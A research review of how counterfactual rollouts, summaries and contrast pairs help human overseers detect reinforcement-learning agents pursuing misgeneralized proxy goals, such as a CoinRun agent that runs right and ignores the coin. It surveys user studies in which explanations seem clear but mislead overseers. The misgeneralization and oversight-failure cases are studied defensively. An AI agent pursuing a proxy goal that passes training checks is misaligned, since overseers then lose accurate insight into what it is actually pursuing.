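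Suppose the CoinRun agent has learned to go right. At the edge of a pit, its network might predict a reward of 9 for jumping and 0 for walking on, so the moment scores 9 and goes into the summary. The agent would jump under every candidate goal, so the clip has an expected information gain of zero. Then suppose a designer includes levels with moved coins, and the agent is one step from a coin. If its estimates aren't affected by the coin, they might range only from 8.8 to 9 across all its actions. The moment scores 0.2, and the program leaves it out. But the real reward is 10 for taking that step and 0 for running on to the end, so the overseer needs to see this clip most.

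The estimates may not match the goal that guides the agent's actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the real CoinRun agent's estimates were highest beside the end wall, although the agent ran on through the wall when it could. A summary based on those estimates might therefore draw attention to the wall and suggest a goal the agent wasn't pursuing.

An overseer could in principle notice that an important moment is missing. To test this, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people hand-built sets of critical states from the game Pong. One set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, and people trusted that agent much less. Another left out a state in which the paddle had to move up at once to reach the ball. This omission did not significantly lower people's trust, although they were slightly more inclined to take control. A designer could instead search for omissions by scoring how much each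 state matters under the intended reward, then showing the high-scoring states that rank as unimportant by the agent's own estimates. This would find the moved coin, but only if the designer had already thought to include levels with moved coins.

Huang and colleagues also suspected, but did not establish, that an agent with strange critical states will fail somewhere outside its training, even if it performs well in training. If they are right, overseers could use the agent's estimates in familiar situations to detect a problem that its actions there don't reveal.

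*Know your Trajectory* (2025) describes another weakness. The researchers took the run that the traditional Q-value gap ranked highest and generated alternatives branching off from it. In two standard control problems, one of them landing a simulated spacecraft, some of the alternatives were better than the original. With a modified score, they found a run whose alternatives were all worse, which makes it a better choice for explaining why a good agent acts as it does. But an overseer looking for a wrong goal might learn more from the first run, because an agent that passes up a better path may be pursuing a goal other than the intended one.

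### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

Frost and colleagues argued that even the most informative training clips may reveal little about what an agent will do elsewhere. Ideally, their exploring policy would steer the agent to the states it will meet in use, then hand back control. Nobody knows those states in advance, so the researchers aimed to cover all reachable states evenly. Their grid was simple enough that they could write the exploring policy by hand, so the experiment didn't test whether a program could learn to explore this well.

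In the four-room experiment, people who had seen altered starts identified the agent's real behaviour in an unfamiliar room 36.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for those who had seen its most certain moments (by the entropy test) and 4% for those who had seen random runs. The advantage of the altered starts was statistically significant, although each group had only ten people. Guessing would give 33.3%, so the random runs and the most certain moments misled people. Those clips all came from runs that began in the agent's original room and never showed the unfamiliar one, and selecting the most certain moments couldn't make up for that omission.

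Some of the altered starts were in the unfamiliar room, but perhaps too few for people to do clearly better than guessing. The clips covered the whole grid, so if the four rooms were about the same size, only two or three of the ten clips would have started there.

On the second task, predicting success or failure, the groups averaged between 63% and 69%. The differences were not significant, though with only 17 to 21 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest one. The task used two agents, each able to succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group's average.

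A more basic limit for goal misgeneralization is that the exploring policy can take the agent only to reachable states, whereas methods that generate altered images of a game can also produce unreachable ones. In a CoinRun training level, the coin is beside the end wall wherever the agent starts, so the agent would run rightward to it whichever goal it had. Frost and colleagues expected their method to help little with situations that the agent could never reach in training, and a level with a moved coin is one of them.

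Altered starts are more promising in Monster Gridworld. An exploring policy could keep the agent alive until the monsters were dead, then hand back control so that overseers could see whether the agent kept collecting shields. Altered starts can therefore expose a proxy goal when the training environment contains a situation that distinguishes it from the intended goal, but the agent seldom reaches that situation.

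### Comparing two agents

Separate summaries of two agents can look alike even when the agents behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore developed a program called DISAGREEMENTS, which runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When they choose different actions, the program lets the second agent go its own way for a few steps, records where it ends up, and returns it to the point of disagreement. It later swaps the agents' roles. To decide which disagreements to show, it compares the states the agents reach:

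importance = | V(first agent's last state) − V(second agent's last state) |

Here V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In one experiment, 74 people compared agents of different skill at Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. In all three pairings, people who saw clips of the agents' disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

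In a second experiment, Amitai and Amir tested whether people could recognise what cars had been trained to do. They trained cars with different rewards, such as for speed or for keeping their distance, and asked 45 people which trait was stronger in which car. In one of two pairings, people did significantly better with disagreements than with HIGHLIGHTS clips. Much of that difference arose because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In the other pairing, people did worse with disagreements on one question, though not significantly.

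The importance formula has a flaw when agents have different goals. Suppose one agent wants the coin, another wants to go right, and they part ways at a moved coin. Their estimates might be:

| Where an agent ends up | Coin-seeker's estimate | Right-goer's estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the coin | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| At the right-hand end | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The sums are equal, so the importance is zero and the program would rank this disagreement last. The formula favours cases in which both agents assign a higher value to the same end state, which usually means one agent was more skilful.

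Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. Their program attributes a disagreement to different preferences if it passes three tests:

1. Both agents strongly prefer their own action to the others.
2. Before they part, the agents estimate their prospects to be about equally good.
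3. After a set number of steps, each agent estimates its own new state to be about as good as the other agent estimates its own.

The coin example passes the third test because each agent ends up in a state that it rates at 1. If one agent had fallen into a pit, its estimate would be much lower, and the program would attribute the disagreement to ability. This distinction is close to the one between goal misgeneralization and capability failure. However, the test relies on the agents' estimates, so an agent that got stuck but kept predicting success could pass.

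Once the program has collected such disagreements, it compares the states the agents end up in and reports the features that differ significantly. Gajcin and colleagues applied it to two cars merging into another lane, one trained to put safety first and the other speed. A user could learn from it, for instance, that one car tends to end up at a higher speed, without anyone having listed that as a hypothesis. However, the program can only report features that are included in the description of the state.

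An overseer with only one suspect agent needs another to compare it with, and can get one by repeating the training with a different random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that maze agents trained this way often differed over whether to go to a red line or a green one, so a comparison could have revealed a goal that nobody had thought to list. But both agents may learn the same proxy, and then comparing them won't reveal it.

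The agents must also meet situations in which they would disagree. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, used a search program to create them. It placed two robots in identical copies of a crowd and controlled the environment, looking for sequences of events that would make the robots behave differently. During a run, it earned reward for differences between the robots' actions. At the end, it earned more if they had finished in different states, measured by the sum of squared differences:

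d = Σ (s₁[i] − s₂[i])²

where s₁[i] and s₂[i] are the i-th features of the two robots' final states. Without this second part, the program could score well with robots that kept swerving in opposite directions but ended up in the same place.

Forty people judged robots at three stages of training. They picked the better of two robots 95% of the time after watching situations found by the search, compared with 54% after watching randomly generated ones. With the search's situations, 65% ranked all three robots correctly, compared with 30% with the random ones. These are large effects, and the method uses neither a list of goals nor the robots' own estimates. But the robots differed in training time, and participants judged which was better, not what each was trying to do. In CoinRun, such a search could find a level that reveals the agent's goal only if its designers had let it move the coin.

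### Forcing a different action

Amitai and colleagues adapted DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent by comparing its run with what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. They first selected moments by the gap in Q-values, but the cars returned to their original course so quickly that the two videos looked almost the same. They therefore let both versions run for several steps and selected the moments that led to the largest difference between the agent's estimates of the two final states.

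Their agents had three known rewards, for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants saw videos of the alternative actions, bar charts of how much of each reward the agent expected from an action, or both. They then judged which of two kinds of reward an agent cared about more. These are the average proportions of correct answers:

| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
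|---|---|---|
| A summary of the agent's driving only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Alternative actions | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward charts | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Alternative actions and reward charts | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. The scores are more useful for comparing the groups than for judging how well participants did. Choosing randomly between two rewards would score 0.5 on average, yet Amitai and colleagues describe both kinds of explanation as better than random.

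In the first study, the combination helped most with an agent whose lane changes tended to be correlated with driving in the right-hand lane. That is encouraging, since a learned proxy is also correlated with the intended goal in training. But the charts can show only the rewards that the designers defined. The CoinRun agent's chart would have a single bar, for the coin, and would not show that the agent was moving to the right.

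The videos alone would not help much in CoinRun either. If the program forced the agent to step left in a training level, it would turn round and run right again whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. Amitai and colleagues note that agents can often undo a single changed action, and suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the method works only when the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, not when it sets a continuous value such as a steering angle.

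Research on this approach is still limited. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. It is also unclear how much people gain from contrast itself. In a study of 82 people, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) found that participants preferred explanations of an agent's overall strategy to explanations of single actions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people generally preferred a complete description of an agent's policy to a contrastive one if the complete description was the same length or shorter. When the contrastive description was much shorter, there was no significant difference.

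### Explaining a learned reward function

Designers who can't write down a reward often train a network on people's judgments or demonstrations to supply one. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, used contrast pairs to help people understand such a network. Each pair shows two short runs that start in the same state, along with the average reward the network gives each run. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving, a viewer can guess that the network penalizes swerving.

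They tested this in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They fitted a reward network to 1,000 runs by an expert agent and trained a new agent on that network. From each of the new agent's runs, a program then generated alternatives and chose the best pair. It favoured pairs that:

- received very different rewards
- were otherwise similar to each other
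- differed from earlier pairs
- began at a moment when the agent strongly preferred some actions
- had an alternative that scored well on the reward network, and so was one the agent might plausibly take
- were short

One method generated the alternatives by making the agent deviate three times and then letting it continue as usual. A more thorough search through possible action sequences produced better pairs by these criteria, but took about 15 seconds per pair instead of five.

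The test used a second neural network in place of a human viewer. The network learned from 800 pairs of runs, with each run described by 46 features that the researchers had chosen, and then predicted the rewards of runs it hadn't seen. It learned most from the pairs found by the thorough search and much less from random ones. Even so, the correlation between its predictions and the real rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. Giving more weight to large differences in reward improved the predictions most. Wehner and colleagues caution that they studied only one reward function in one environment, and that people may need different pairs than a neural network does, particularly shorter and simpler ones.

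The method could reveal that a reward network has learned a proxy, such as time spent near the fire extinguisher. It is much less informative about an agent that has misgeneralized from a correct reward. In CoinRun, a contrast pair would show a reward of 10 for a run that reaches a moved coin and 0 for one that passes it by. Both figures would be correct, but an overseer who took them as a description of the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin.

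## Do explanations that seem clear lead people to the right goal?

If the explanations people found clearest also led them to the right goal, choosing rollouts would be fairly easy. A designer could show overseers several kinds of contrast pair, ask which made the most sense, and produce more like those. The case for spontaneous counterfactuals depends on something like this link between clarity and correctness, but the case for choosing rollouts by their diagnostic value doesn't, because an overseer could learn a lot from a rollout that looks strange.

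Researchers have tested how well explanations that seem clear lead people to correct conclusions, though mostly with explanations other than counterfactual rollouts. People's opinions of an explanation have usually been a poor guide to whether it helped them.

### Four Ms. Pacman agents

The most direct test is *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, for which Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

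- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat power pills and ghosts:** +1 for each pill and each ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal is irrational by human standards. Towers and colleagues included it because someone debugging an agent needs to recognize odd as well as sensible behaviour.

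They then recruited 100 people online. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, then chose which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The first was a video of what the agent had done from a similar moment in its training. The second described the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence giving the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced that action.

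Guessing would give 25% correct. In this table, "confident" combines the top two of five levels of confidence:

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
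| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped with every goal. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with nine or fewer for each of the other explanations. The video showed a stretch of behaviour, whereas the next-action sentence and the saliency map each explained a single action. Several goals can lead to the same action at a given moment, so knowing that the agent is about to turn left may hardly help people identify its goal.

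People didn't notice this. They rated their understanding of the next-action sentences almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, although they were right only about half as often. They gave the expected rewards the lowest rating but scored second best with them. (That result came almost entirely from one goal. Only the agent trained to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign.)

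Across all four explanations, people were confident in 54% of their answers, and 38% of those answers were right. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentences, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time.

### Which goals people confused

Even with the video, people mixed up goals that lead to similar play. For the dot-eating agent, they chose "power pills and ghosts" 46 times and the right answer 41 times. For the agent trained to lose a life, 45 of 100 answers were right, but 28 were "power pills and ghosts" and 21 were "survive". Perhaps an agent that runs at ghosts to die looks much like one that runs at them to eat them.

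With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents, so a score close to chance can hide a consistent mistake. For example, people most often thought the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the parts of the screen that matter to the network and the parts people expect to matter for a given goal.

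People showed a different bias with the next-action sentences. Each goal was the right answer 100 times, but people chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "power pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues conjecture that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose its lives, and say that this needs further research. The numbers only partly fit the conjecture, because people chose "power pills and ghosts" least often, even though it is a sensible goal. The bias also raised their score on the survival agent. They identified it 46.5% of the time, but they would have got 36% by giving the same mix of answers at random.

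If people resist attributing irrational goals, overseers may be slow to suspect that an agent in a game about coins is ignoring the coins. But the task in this study was easier than diagnosing goal misgeneralization, because participants chose from a list that contained the right answer and the agents' ordinary play revealed their goals. The most successful explanation, a video of a similar moment in training, would mislead someone watching the CoinRun agent because it would show the agent running to the coin.

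### When altered images helped

Counterfactual images helped people a great deal in identifying a faulty agent in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Olson and colleagues used two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, one of which couldn't see its own ship. Sixty people watched both agents play and guessed which was faulty. They then studied ten moments from each agent's game. Each moment was paired with an altered image in which the agent would supposedly act differently, with the changes highlighted. For each moment, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. They then saw a tally of their own ticks and guessed again.

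Half of the participants saw images that a neural network had generated by changing the original as little as possible. Of these 30 people, 17 identified the faulty agent before seeing the images and 27 afterwards. Eighteen were also able to say that the agent could not see its ship, which none had been able to do before. The ship did not move in any of the images generated for the faulty agent, which gave people a simple pattern to notice.

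The other 30 people saw real frames, which a program had picked from 25 million as the closest match to the original in which the agent acted differently. Their correct answers fell from 19 to 14, which could be chance, and only five named the flaw, about as many as would be expected from guessing. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways, for instance by missing a whole group of enemies. Both groups saw the tally, so it can't explain the gap.

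This supports the argument that overseers must be able to follow a contrast to learn from it. But it doesn't support choosing contrasts by asking people what they find helpful, because all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who did worse after seeing them.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained one Pacman agent on the normal score, which rewards eating ghosts that have turned blue, one on power pills alone, and one on avoiding ghosts. Their 81 participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy. People who saw only those moments got an average of 0.8 of the three agents right. Those who also saw counterfactual images made by Olson and colleagues' method averaged 1.18, and those who also saw images made by the paper's new method averaged 1.65, significantly more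 than either of the other groups.

The participants who learned most weren't more satisfied. Average satisfaction was 3.77 out of 5 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with the older method's images, and the new images didn't raise it significantly above either figure. Some people complained about visual glitches. The new images also didn't help people choose which agent would score the most points or survive the longest in the game.

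The gain in understanding may be somewhat overstated. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then removed those who had answered carelessly or had never looked at the counterfactuals. The second check could not remove anyone from the group without counterfactuals, and that group lost no one. The group with the new images lost seven people, who might have lowered its average.

Many of the images were also wrong about what the agent would do. When Huber and colleagues fed the new images to the Pacman agents, the agents took the stated action only 46% to 59% of the time. With images from the older method, the Pacman agents did so 20% to 28% of the time, and the Space Invaders agents from the original study 17% to 18%. Most people in that study had therefore found the faulty agent with the help of images that were usually wrong about what it would do. Huber and colleagues suggest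 that the older method tends to leave irrelevant objects unchanged, which was enough to reveal the agent's blindness to the ship. Counterfactual rollouts avoid such errors because they show what the agent actually does in the altered situation.

### When contrasts added little

To avoid showing unreachable situations, *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for ones that the agent could reach in a few steps, through actions it would plausibly take, and in which it would choose the action the viewer asked about. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it in a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way.

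In one test, 121 people studied ten moments from an agent's play, with counterfactuals for each, then predicted the agent's actions in new situations without any explanation. Those who had seen the program's counterfactuals got 76% right, significantly more than the 71% for those who had seen counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method. They also rated the explanations as more useful, more detailed and more complete, so the ratings agreed with the accuracy results in this case.

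People were no better at recognizing what the agents were trying to do with the new counterfactuals than with the older ones. One agent took longer routes to avoid the cost of knocking down walls, while the other knocked them down to finish quickly. When asked which agent to use to save money or time, people were right 53% of the time with the new counterfactuals and 59% with the older ones, which was not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. People could predict about three-quarters of the agents' actions but could barely tell which agent saved money and which saved time. The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much either kind of counterfactual taught people.

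*ACTER*, by the same researchers, found a clearer split between people's opinions of explanations and their performance. The study showed 60 non-experts ten crashes by a simulated car on a motorway. One group learned which of the car's recent actions to change and what it should have done instead. The other learned only which action to change. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations. The first group found the action to change in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%. The first group worked out how to prevent the crash in 17.03% of cases and the second in 18.5%. Yet the first group felt significantly more confident that they understood the car and rated their explanations as more useful.

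Seeing the alternative action made people more confident without making them better at diagnosis. An overseer who gained confidence this way might stop investigating too soon. The experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals are worthless, though, because both groups knew which action had mattered.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* studies a different contrast, between an agent and another player whose behaviour people already know. Participants memorized the rule of a player called Alice, who moves up in one half of a maze, down in the other, and stays put when something blocks her. They then used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict a new agent's moves. Every branch of the complete tree ended in an action, while some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice".

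The 51 people included in the analysis were right between 72% and 92% of the time, with no significant differences in accuracy. The advantage of complete descriptions mentioned earlier was therefore that people worked faster and found the task easier. The researchers suggest that the effort of remembering Alice's rule may offset the benefit of a shorter explanation. An overseer with a contrast pair has less to remember because both rollouts are visible, but still has to compare them.

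### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the tasks. In Space Invaders, the answer was a single object, and the same clue appeared every time. The crashes were more varied, and people had to connect several actions to an outcome. *ACTER* suggests this complexity is one reason its explanations didn't help. Its participants also had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, whereas those in the Space Invaders study judged the same two agents whose images they had just studied.

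The results also depend on what each explanation was compared with. Counterfactual images looked best when compared with no counterfactuals. *RACCER* and *ACTER* compared two explanations with much in common, so a large difference was less likely. Choosing an agent for a job also requires knowing the game as well as the agent. Someone could correctly see that a Pacman agent hunts blue ghosts and still choose the wrong agent because they don't know how many points the ghosts are worth.

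An overseer who watched ten levels in which only the coin had moved should find the CoinRun agent's failure to respond to the coin about as easy to notice as the ship that never moved. It is harder to work out that the agent is going right rather than heading for the end wall, because no object that the agent ignores would reveal this, and the overseer has to think about where the whole run is leading. The Space Invaders result gives good reason for optimism that overseers will notice the agent ignoring the coin, but the failure to tell a thrifty agent from a hasty one is more relevant to working out what the agent is pursuing instead.

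### Seeing a human purpose

Part of the problem is that people readily explain a machine's behavior by giving it a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked each of them why a blue car had acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated these explanations.

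Raters considered explanations of the car's purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones. The more they thought an explanation referred to the car's goals or intentions, the higher they rated its quality and the more they felt it helped them judge when to trust the car. People were just as likely to refer to the mental states of a self-driving car as to those of a human driver.

In one animation, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians at a crossing. Raters gave an average of 4.8 to the explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe. But a car that had learned to stop at every crossing, like the hypothetical one Huang and colleagues described, would have done the same. The study measured how good the explanations seemed and didn't test whether they were true, and the animated cars had no learned goals for anyone to get right or wrong.

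Gyevnar and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people preferred counterfactuals to explanations that simply named a cause. One such study used a simple program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People may be more inclined to look for a purpose when a system moves and seems to make choices, as a car or a game-playing agent does. When they watch an agent in training, the purpose they think of first will often be the intended goal, since the agent keeps achieving it. A counterfactual rollout that contradicts this purpose may then seem like a worse explanation than one that fits it.

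### Assuming that competence carries over

People may also assume that an agent that is good at one thing is good at another. Huber and colleagues suggest this may be why their participants chose agents poorly. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can score more points by eating blue ghosts than an agent that survives longer, but people often expect the longer-surviving agent to score more. Frost and colleagues' viewers had only seen an agent succeed, and they seem to have made a similar mistake about an unfamiliar room. Neither study directly tested whether people make this assumption.

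The assumption that an agent will behave in new settings as it did in training is partly right in cases of goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skill but not the intended goal. This may make the assumption harder to give up. Someone who sees the CoinRun agent keep its skill in new levels could easily conclude that it will also keep collecting coins.

### Mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the world

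A counterfactual can be true of a model and still give people a false belief about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. In some versions, an AI system predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend each change to Tom.

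In two experiments, with 93 and 271 people, those who read the explanations recommended the changes significantly more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. They didn't rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than the other group did, so the explanations appear to have changed specifically their beliefs about causes. In the first experiment, the explanations had no significant effect on advice about education or about choosing between the public and private sectors, two factors that people already believed affected pay.

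In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn first warned some people that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations were about those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. People who read the warning recommended the changes significantly less strongly (p = 0.01). Their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

An overseer could make a related mistake with the grass-and-sand maze. Suppose a contrast pair changes only the floor, and agent A turns the other way, which shows that it follows the floor. An overseer who trusts the agent might conclude that the floor reliably shows where the pill is, and that following it is a sensible way to pursue the pill. The floor was a reliable sign in the mazes where agent A trained, but it isn't in general. A note beside the pair could explain that it shows what the agent responds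 to, which may not be what matters for the task. The salary experiment makes this worth trying, although it tested beliefs about pay rather than about an agent's goal.

### What to measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on asking people whether they understood an explanation. The answers may depend on who is asked and how the question is worded, and they reflect people's opinions of the explanation rather than whether it works. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with the explanation. Researchers could adapt several of the paper's tests to study goal misgeneralization.

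The most obvious test is to ask people to name the agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers define the goal by the reward the agent trained on, as in the Ms. Pacman study. By that definition, someone who said the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin would be right, even if the agent had learned to go right instead. Researchers would need agents whose goals they had established from behaviour, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. They should also let people answer in their own words before showing them any options, because a list that includes "go right" gives people a hypothesis that a real overseer would have to think of.

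Asking people to predict an agent's next action is easier, but Gyevnar and Towers warn that people may be able to guess the action and that it reveals little about the agent's long-term behaviour. Anyone who has watched the CoinRun agent can predict that it will keep running right in a training level. The questions should therefore use new situations that distinguish between possible goals, including difficult ones like the layouts that most of Lee, Admoni and Simmons's participants got wrong.

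Another option is to ask people which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. This is close to what an overseer needs to know, but a contrast pair could reveal the answer, so the test would have to use changes that people hadn't seen.

Researchers should also measure whether people's confidence matches their accuracy. They could ask participants to assign a probability to each candidate goal and to "something else". They could then score each person with the measure of surprise used earlier, −log₂ of the probability that person gave to the correct option, where a lower score is better.

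Suppose there are two candidate goals, and each of two explanations leads people to the right one 60% of the time. With one explanation, people are 60% sure of their answers. With the other, they are 95% sure. Their average scores are:

0.6 × (−log₂ 0.60) + 0.4 × (−log₂ 0.40) = 0.97 bits

0.6 × (−log₂ 0.95) + 0.4 × (−log₂ 0.05) = 1.77 bits

Someone who knew nothing and gave each goal a 50% probability would score 1 bit. By this measure, the second explanation leaves people worse off than no explanation, even though they choose the right goal more often than by guessing. People might well prefer it in a satisfaction survey, since participants in *ACTER* felt more confident with the explanations they rated more highly.

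Overseers' opinions of rollouts still have some use. Overseers may not bother to study rollouts they find confusing or tedious, and Gyevnar and Towers accept that self-reported measures can complement objective ones. If overseers were equally accurate and equally well calibrated with two sets of rollouts, a designer could reasonably choose the set they found more satisfying.

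## Should overseers choose the rollouts themselves?

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher or a program chose what people saw. An overseer could instead decide what to change in a level, run the agent, and use the result to decide what to change next. Overseers know best what puzzles them, so they might waste less time on rollouts that tell them nothing new. But an overseer with a mistaken belief about the agent may choose tests that could never correct that belief.

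### Why choosing can help

*Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) describes several ways control can help a learner. People can concentrate on useful information they don't yet have and bring about events they would never see by watching. They may also remember the material better. A program that chooses rollouts has to estimate what the overseer is unsure about, whereas an overseer who is wondering about a wall, for example, can change it.

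MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, tested whether choosing examples helps people learn, using drawings of television antennas. The antennas varied in size and angle, and each received one of two channels. In the simpler version of the task, the channel depended on only size or only angle, and people had to learn the size or angle at which the channel changed. Some people designed their own antennas and saw which channel each received, while others saw antennas generated at random.

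The designers were better at classifying new antennas, by 0.73 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 52 participants. A larger experiment added people who saw exactly the antennas that one of the designers had made. These people did worse than the designers even though they had the same information.

*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) reports the original version of this experiment and offers an explanation. People choose examples that test their own hypothesis, and someone with a different hypothesis may learn little from them. If that applies to rollouts, an overseer would learn less from watching a colleague's tests than the colleague did.

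Choice also helps people learn about causes. In four studies in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004), people who could intervene on a causal chain identified its structure correctly more often than people who only observed it. Further experiments ruled out differences in information as the reason. In *Children's active physical learning is as effective and goal-targeted as adults'* (2022), 101 children and 24 adults tried to infer the masses of objects on a screen or the forces between them. Those who could move the objects did better than those who watched.

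The experiment closest to an overseer's task is in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022). In it, 24 people learned how three simulated robots behaved, using a different method for each robot. Each method allowed 25 examples of what the robot would do next. In one, Huang and colleagues' program chose all the examples, based on a model of the viewer's beliefs. In another, people arranged the scene themselves and asked what the robot would do. In the third, they could mix their own examples with ones chosen by a new program.

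The methods differed most clearly with a robot that sorted recycling. People who could mix the two kinds of example predicted 90% of its actions, compared with 68% for people who saw only the examples chosen by Huang and colleagues' program. But only eight people used each method with each robot. Across all three robots, the methods did not differ significantly in how well people predicted actions (p = 0.17) or ranked the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). People who chose every example themselves did about as well as those who mixed.

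Participants liked having a choice, and 92% rated their own examples as important to their learning. These ratings are weak evidence that the examples helped, because people often rate an explanation highly without learning from it. Participants' difficulties may be more informative. Many struggled most with a robot in a small room, even though it had only 400 possible states and the recycling robot had about 80,000. The robot in the room sometimes drove backwards and would enter only odd-numbered doors. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that it was hard to understand because it defied people's expectations, as an agent with a misgeneralized goal often will.

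These participants could create new situations, which is more useful than searching old ones. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a tool that lets people use their own queries to search for particular behaviour by a simulated highway driver. An overseer who could search only recordings of CoinRun training would never find an episode with the coin in a different place.

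A participant in Qian and Unhelkar's study wrote that choosing examples "allowed me to test my hypothesis". How much choosing helps depends on which tests people choose.

### The 2-4-6 task

In an experiment published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. He told them that 2-4-6 fitted the rule. They could then propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. They announced the rule when they felt sure of it.

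Suppose someone believes the rule is "numbers rising by two". They try 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, then 1-3-5. All of these fit, so they announce their rule and learn that it is wrong. The actual rule was any three rising numbers. They could not have discovered this by trying more triples that rise by two, because those also fit the actual rule. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, since it breaks their rule but fits the actual one. Only 6 of Wason's 29 participants found the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

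An overseer who has watched the CoinRun agent in training could make the same mistake. Suppose the overseer believes that the agent runs to the right-hand end because the coin is there. To test this, the overseer asks for levels with more enemies, then wider pits, then different scenery, but leaves the coin at the end each time. The agent runs to the end in all of them, as it would have wherever the coin was, so these levels could not have corrected the overseer. A level with the coin near the start can reveal the mistake, as 1-2-3 does, because the overseer expects the agent to stop at the coin and it runs on to the end.

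### When testing positive cases works

In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing cases that fit your hypothesis, which they called positive testing, is often the best way to prove it wrong. They were replying to a common reading of Wason's result, that people should try to disprove their own hypotheses.

Let H be the cases in which the hypothesis predicts "yes" and T the cases in which the true answer is "yes". A positive test exposes a mistake if the answer turns out to be "no", and a negative test exposes one if the answer turns out to be "yes". Suppose that H and T each cover a fraction p of all cases, and that a fraction x of all cases is in H but not T, with the same fraction in T but not H. The chances of exposing the mistake are then:

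P(not T | H) = x / p for a positive test

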